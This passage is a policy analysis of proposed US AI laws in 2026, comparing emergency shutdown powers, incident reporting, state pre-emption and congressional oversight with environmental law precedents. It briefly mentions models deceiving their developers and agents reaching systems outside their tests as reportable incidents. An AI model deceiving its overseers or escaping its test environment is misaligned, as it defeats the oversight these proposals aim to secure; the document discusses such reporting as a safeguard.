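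If officials could instead issue an order for any breach of the Act, they could enforce more of its duties, but not duties the Act leaves out. For example, the revisions would extend incident reporting to critical infrastructure, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for corporate risk managers. An order might then require a developer to report its model's part in a blackout, but not to repair the model.

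Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not limit the danger to listed routes, and Jacobs's concerns include critical infrastructure and "the systems we all depend on". Under that wording, a supervised blackout could qualify if another one seemed close. A slow harm, such as bad medical advice that kills people one at a time over several years, might be serious but not immediate. Beyer says the sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so they could still add a list.

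The table compares these proposals with two others from 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would also require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

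| Proposal | Power | Trigger | Would a likely second blackout qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce may suspend development or deployment | Present or impending catastrophic risk, by the bill's listed routes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, November revisions | Corrective orders | Depends on the full text | No, if the orders depend on the July definition |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Emergency authority to stop a model | "Serious and immediate danger" | Possibly |
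| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security may order emergency action | AI that could cause catastrophic harm | Possibly, depending on how the bill defines such harm |
| Anthropic's draft | Government may block release or use | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | No |

### Fair notice

The American workplace clause covers only recognised hazards, so employers have fair notice of what they may be punished for. If a legislature dropped the recognition test to cover more new dangers, companies would have less warning.

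Corrective orders avoid much of this conflict, because officials can give the warning first and punish only disobedience. British safety inspectors, for example, can immediately prohibit an activity that they believe involves a risk of serious injury, even if the company has broken no rule. Ignoring the prohibition is an offence, but the company can appeal to a tribunal.

The same approach could work for the model that misread dates in a bank, a clinic and a benefits office. An official could describe the errors, order a repair within a week and fine the developer only if it refused. Nobody would have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the fault. The law would have to let the official act on serious harm of any kind, which is broader than the July definition of catastrophic risk.

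### Discretion and political abuse

Broad triggers give officials a lot of discretion. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act as applying to models "that the government deems too dangerous". Bureau of AI objects that "serious and immediate danger" calls for judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret it under pressure.

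Better drafting can only partly solve this. Suppose suspending a model for a week would cost its users $40 million, and officials fear an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an accident that week exceeds one in 250. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident that accurately. A statute could still specify what evidence counts, such as a repeated test failure or an earlier accident with the same cause.

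A president could also use the power to punish a company he disliked. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, describes several safeguards against this in the July version of the bill. The developer could ask for a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. But a developer that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to halt a model to a judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Requiring a judge's decision gives more protection against abuse but may take longer in an emergency.

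Later review can also correct honest mistakes. In 2013 British inspectors issued a notice barring Chevron from using some stairways on a North Sea platform because the stairways looked dangerously corroded. Chevron had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal could consider the new evidence and cancel the notice. An AI developer could similarly be allowed to show that a suspended model was safe, though testing a model for an unfamiliar danger is much harder than testing a piece of steel.

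Narrow triggers do not prevent abuse if officials have other powers. The July bill would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but they could still give a different reason and use another law. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to require licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If an AI law left out emergency powers, the government could therefore still use other powers, which might have weaker safeguards against abuse.

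Officials may also fail to act when they should. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government must always keep the authority to step in when private safety reviewers fail, but the Denka case shows that a new administration can stop using such an authority. American waste law has a partial remedy. If the EPA does nothing about an imminent danger, people can themselves ask a court to order a clean-up. An equivalent right in an AI law would let a hospital or a state government seek an order against a dangerous model if the Secretary of Commerce declined to issue one.

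## Would one office and shared incident reporting join up separate laws?

Officials can use an emergency power only after they learn of a danger. When laws are separate, each official may see only part of that danger. A government that doesn't want to rewrite its laws can put the people who apply them into one agency, or make companies report everything to one place. The United States did both for pollution.

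### One agency, several offices

Nixon's advisers did not want separate divisions for air, water and land inside the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). William Ruckelshaus, its first head, planned to get rid of them in three stages. In December 1970 he took over existing offices for air, water, pesticides, radiation and solid waste. In April 1971 he grouped them under two assistant administrators and set up agency-wide offices for enforcement, research and planning. The third stage, breaking up the old offices, never happened. The agency still has separate offices for air, water and land.

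The statutes did much to keep the agency's offices separate. They gave each office its own deadlines, and citizens could sue if the agency missed them, so a manager who lent staff to another programme risked losing in court. Much of the money was also restricted to one medium. Congress funded the states' air work through one grant and their water work through another, and it did not generally let states combine such grants until 1996. Supervision of the agency was also divided within Congress. In 1991 the legal scholar Richard Lazarus counted about twenty standing committees that shared it.

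The agency studied the consequences itself in a 1987 report called *Unfinished Business*, for which about 75 of its senior staff compared 31 environmental problems by risk. They found that the agency's efforts matched public concern more closely than they matched the staff's own risk estimates. Indoor radon, for example, ranked high on risk but received little attention, while old hazardous waste sites received a lot despite ranking lower.

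In a 1995 review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency break down the walls between its offices and that Congress combine the statutes. Congress left them separate. The agency was already trying to plan rules for whole industries, such as oil refining and printing, through its Common Sense Initiative. In 1997 Congress's audit office found that the programme was making slow progress, partly because the companies, campaigners and officials involved struggled to agree on large changes.

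The merger helped where the statutes left decisions to the agency's head. In 1994 Carol Browner, who then held that post, put most of the enforcement staff in one office, which made it easier for a single team to inspect a refinery under the air, water and waste laws. But the team still had to find a breach of one of those laws, and could not penalise the refinery solely for its total pollution.

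### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress had more success joining up information. After the Bhopal disaster and a smaller leak at a West Virginia plant owned by the same company, it passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The Act created the Toxics Release Inventory, the register economists later used to look for cross-media transfer.

A plant in a listed industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year made or processed, or 10,000 pounds a year used in some other way. The plant fills in one form per chemical, with separate entries for leaks to the air, chimney emissions, each stream it discharges into, underground wells, landfills, and shipments to sewage works or waste companies. The list began with about 300 chemicals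 and now has around 800. The law does not require plants to release less, but anyone can look up what they reported.

The first reports covered 1987 and became public in June 1989. James Hamilton, a political economist, found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and the late 1990s, reported releases fell by nearly half for the chemicals and industries that the register had covered from the start.

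Researchers cannot easily tell how much of that fall came from disclosure. All the covered plants had to start reporting at about the same time, so there are no similar plants that kept their releases private to compare them with, and there are no comparable figures from before 1987. Other pressures to cut releases also grew in those years. Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollutants in 1990, and the EPA persuaded nearly 1,300 companies to join a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 chemicals.

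Some of the reported fall in releases did not happen. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from air monitors and found that the readings did not match large reported cuts in lead and nitric acid. The reporting thresholds also distort the totals. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its releases may fall by only 40 pounds, but it no longer has to report, so the register shows a fall of 2,000. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

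The register's value as a shared set of facts is much clearer. It revealed emissions large enough to help change Congress's view of toxic air pollution, and it let outsiders compare what a plant released into the air with what it discharged in its wastewater. Congress did not have to merge the air and water laws for this to happen.

### Finding a common cause in AI complaints

A shared register could help with AI faults that affect several sectors. Suppose a financial regulator, a health regulator and a benefits ombudsman each receive an average of 30 complaints a month about AI. If the complaints are independent, each monthly count will typically vary by chance by about 5.5, the square root of the average. Then an update makes one model misread dates, which adds eight complaints to each body's monthly count.

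A rise of eight is only about 1.5 times the usual variation, so none of the three officials would have much reason to investigate. Together they normally receive 90 complaints, with a usual variation of 9.5. The extra 24 complaints are 2.5 times that variation, enough to justify a closer look. If every complaint named the model and its version, an analyst could quickly see which update caused the increase.

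The FRONTIER Act would create an office to collect AI incident reports, but for a narrower purpose. The July U.S. House text would let developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The office would also keep a registry of frontier developers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the first federal one.

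A model misreading dates would not normally count as a critical safety incident, so the office would probably never hear about it. Even if the office did receive a report, the bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, so the office would probably need clearer authority to warn a banking or health regulator.

The public would learn much less than it does from the Toxics Release Inventory. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report containing only "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. Investors and customers who never heard about an incident could not respond by valuing the company's shares lower or taking their business elsewhere.

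However, confidentiality can make people more willing to report. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential accounts of near misses to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an accidental violation. An AI office could publish what went wrong without naming the developer, though there are so few frontier developers that readers might often guess which one it was.

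### Near misses and deception

Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to near misses and to cases where a model deceives its developer. The July text covers such deception only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it was doubtful whether the Hugging Face breach met that condition.

A duty to report near misses within 72 hours could have warned officials in that case. OpenAI would have had to report what one of its teams noticed in late May, and officials could have asked in early June how the company had closed the gap. But the team did not make the significance of what it had noticed clear even to colleagues, so it might not have filed a report either. The definition of a near miss would have to describe events that an engineer can recognise, such as an agent connecting to any system outside its test.

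A shared reporting system would also have to limit the number of reports. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000 as a possible near miss. If each of those 100 daily reports took an official two hours to review, the office would need 25 full-time staff for that one company. Under a workable rule, developers might report immediately when an agent reaches an outside system and summarize everything else monthly.

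### The office in the July bill

The July bill sets up the office in one line of its definitions, which describes an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The president nominates the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The bill does not authorise a budget for the office or give it special powers to hire experts. The office may charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

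Within 180 days of enactment, this small office would have to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, write licensing rules for the private organisations that review the largest developers, define which changes to a model or framework count as significant, and open the reporting channels. A new office could easily spend much of that time finding a head and staff. The EPA, despite its divisions, started with several thousand employees who already knew their programmes.

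The more generous June draft gave most of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, compared with its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

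The draft also banned companies from retaliating against whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could report an incident through the public channel, but might hesitate without protection against dismissal. Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests, so if employees stayed silent, the office would lose one of its few independent sources.

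### A select committee on AI

Congress divides AI among committees much as it divided pollution. The House referred the July bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee, each to consider the parts within its jurisdiction, according to the House's record of the bill.

Some senators want one body to look at the whole subject. In September Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. He proposed a committee that would have the "power and resources" to keep up with the technology and could complement the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper,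 2026).

In reply, Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers instead, with stronger oversight by the existing committees, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set guardrails quickly.

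The existing committees have good reasons to object to a new panel. It would either take work from chairs who have built up staff and knowledge or duplicate their work. It could also slow bills by adding another round of hearings.

The House had this argument over climate change in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a select committee on energy independence and global warming. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were as useful as feathers on a fish. The House created the committee but gave it no power to write legislation. It held dozens of hearings, but the climate bill the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce. Republicans closed the select committee in 2011.

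A powerful committee can grow too close to the industry it oversees. Critics thought this had happened to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was created in 1946, could write bills, and dominated nuclear policy for three decades. Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would face similar pressure from a few rich companies, and public hearings would help it resist. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private three years earlier.

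### Federal floors and ceilings

When Congress leaves a harm out of a law, whether a state may deal with it depends on pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. States can go further than a federal floor, which sets only a minimum, but not further than a federal ceiling.

The Clean Air Act sets both floors and ceilings on how strict state rules can be, but for factories it mainly sets a floor. The EPA can impose its own plan if a state's plan for meeting the air quality limits is inadequate, and states may set stricter rules for their factories. California, for example, started its own programme for toxic air pollutants in 1983, when the federal list was still very short.

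For new cars, the Act mostly stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, because manufacturers sell the same models across the country. Only California may set its own standards, if the EPA grants it a waiver. Other states may adopt California's standards but not set their own, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. But the arrangement depends on continued federal support. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's waivers, and the state sued.

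The table compares the Act with the recent AI proposals.

| Measure | Effect on state law | What states could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act: factories | Federal floor | Stricter limits |
| Clean Air Act: new cars | Federal ceiling, with an exception for California | California's standards, with a waiver; other states may copy them |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No direct displacement; agencies challenge state laws and may withhold funds | Any duty that survives in court |
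| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Ceiling on laws about model development, for three years | Rules on deployment and use; general law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Ceiling on developers' duties of transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk | Rules on businesses that use AI; protection of minors; general law |
| Floor proposals, November 2026 | Federal floor | Stricter duties |

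The executive order has had limited results because a president cannot displace state laws by decree. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that by June only the Justice Department had met the order's deadlines. The Commerce Department had not published the list of "onerous" state laws it was supposed to use to withhold broadband money. The Justice Department did win an early victory in Colorado, where it joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's AI Act and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. But each lawsuit deals with one statute and needs constitutional grounds. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

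Trahan's office likened the June draft to the Clean Air Act because state attorneys general would help enforce it. The two are similar only in enforcement. Under the draft, states could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, but they could not set stricter rules on model development, whereas the Clean Air Act lets them do so for factories.

The July text also limits those lawsuits. If the federal attorney general has already sued over a violation, a state may not start its own case over it until the federal one ends. If the state sued first, its case must pause. The Clean Air Act similarly restricts lawsuits by private citizens, but only while the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. The July bill has no such condition, so a federal official could hold up the states by filing a weak case and letting it drag on.

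### Uniform rules or state gap-filling

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to avoid differing state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praises its uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". A developer normally offers the same model in every state, so a strict rule in one state can change the product for everyone. People in Ohio, for example, may have to live with California's choices without a vote in its elections.

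How much a patchwork of state laws burdens companies depends on whether the rules conflict. If one state wants an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. But it cannot obey both states if one orders it to publish a security flaw at once and the other forbids publication until the flaw is fixed. The three state frontier laws are much closer to the first case, since their definitions are nearly identical. The argument for a ceiling would be stronger if states began to prescribe different ways of building a model.

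State legislators answer that they see harms early and can act while Congress is stuck. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reports that more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pre-emption provision in the June draft. They warned that it would override state laws on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse material and put nothing in their place. They also expected technology companies to use the provision in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace.

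The July bill addresses part of this objection by naming the subjects on which it would bar state laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, welcomes the narrower pre-emption. The June draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, but the official summary of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention an expiry date. A time limit would force Congress to reconsider whether the federal rules had kept up.

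Chemical law offers another way to reconcile the two sides. Under the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act, a state generally cannot impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating its risks, but it regains that power if the agency misses its deadline. An AI law could similarly displace state duties only for risks the federal office had taken up. States could then require developers to assess a supervised blackout until a federal rule covered it. This would suit emergent risks better than a fixed ceiling, because a state could act on a new danger before Congress recognized it.

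### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

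To pass most bills, the new majority will still need at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes, and Hickenlooper's letter puts the Democrats at no more than 56 seats. President Trump, who wants a single national standard with few burdens, could veto a bill that set only a minimum standard, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

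The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January, so a federal ceiling passed after that would have to displace three state laws already in force instead of one.
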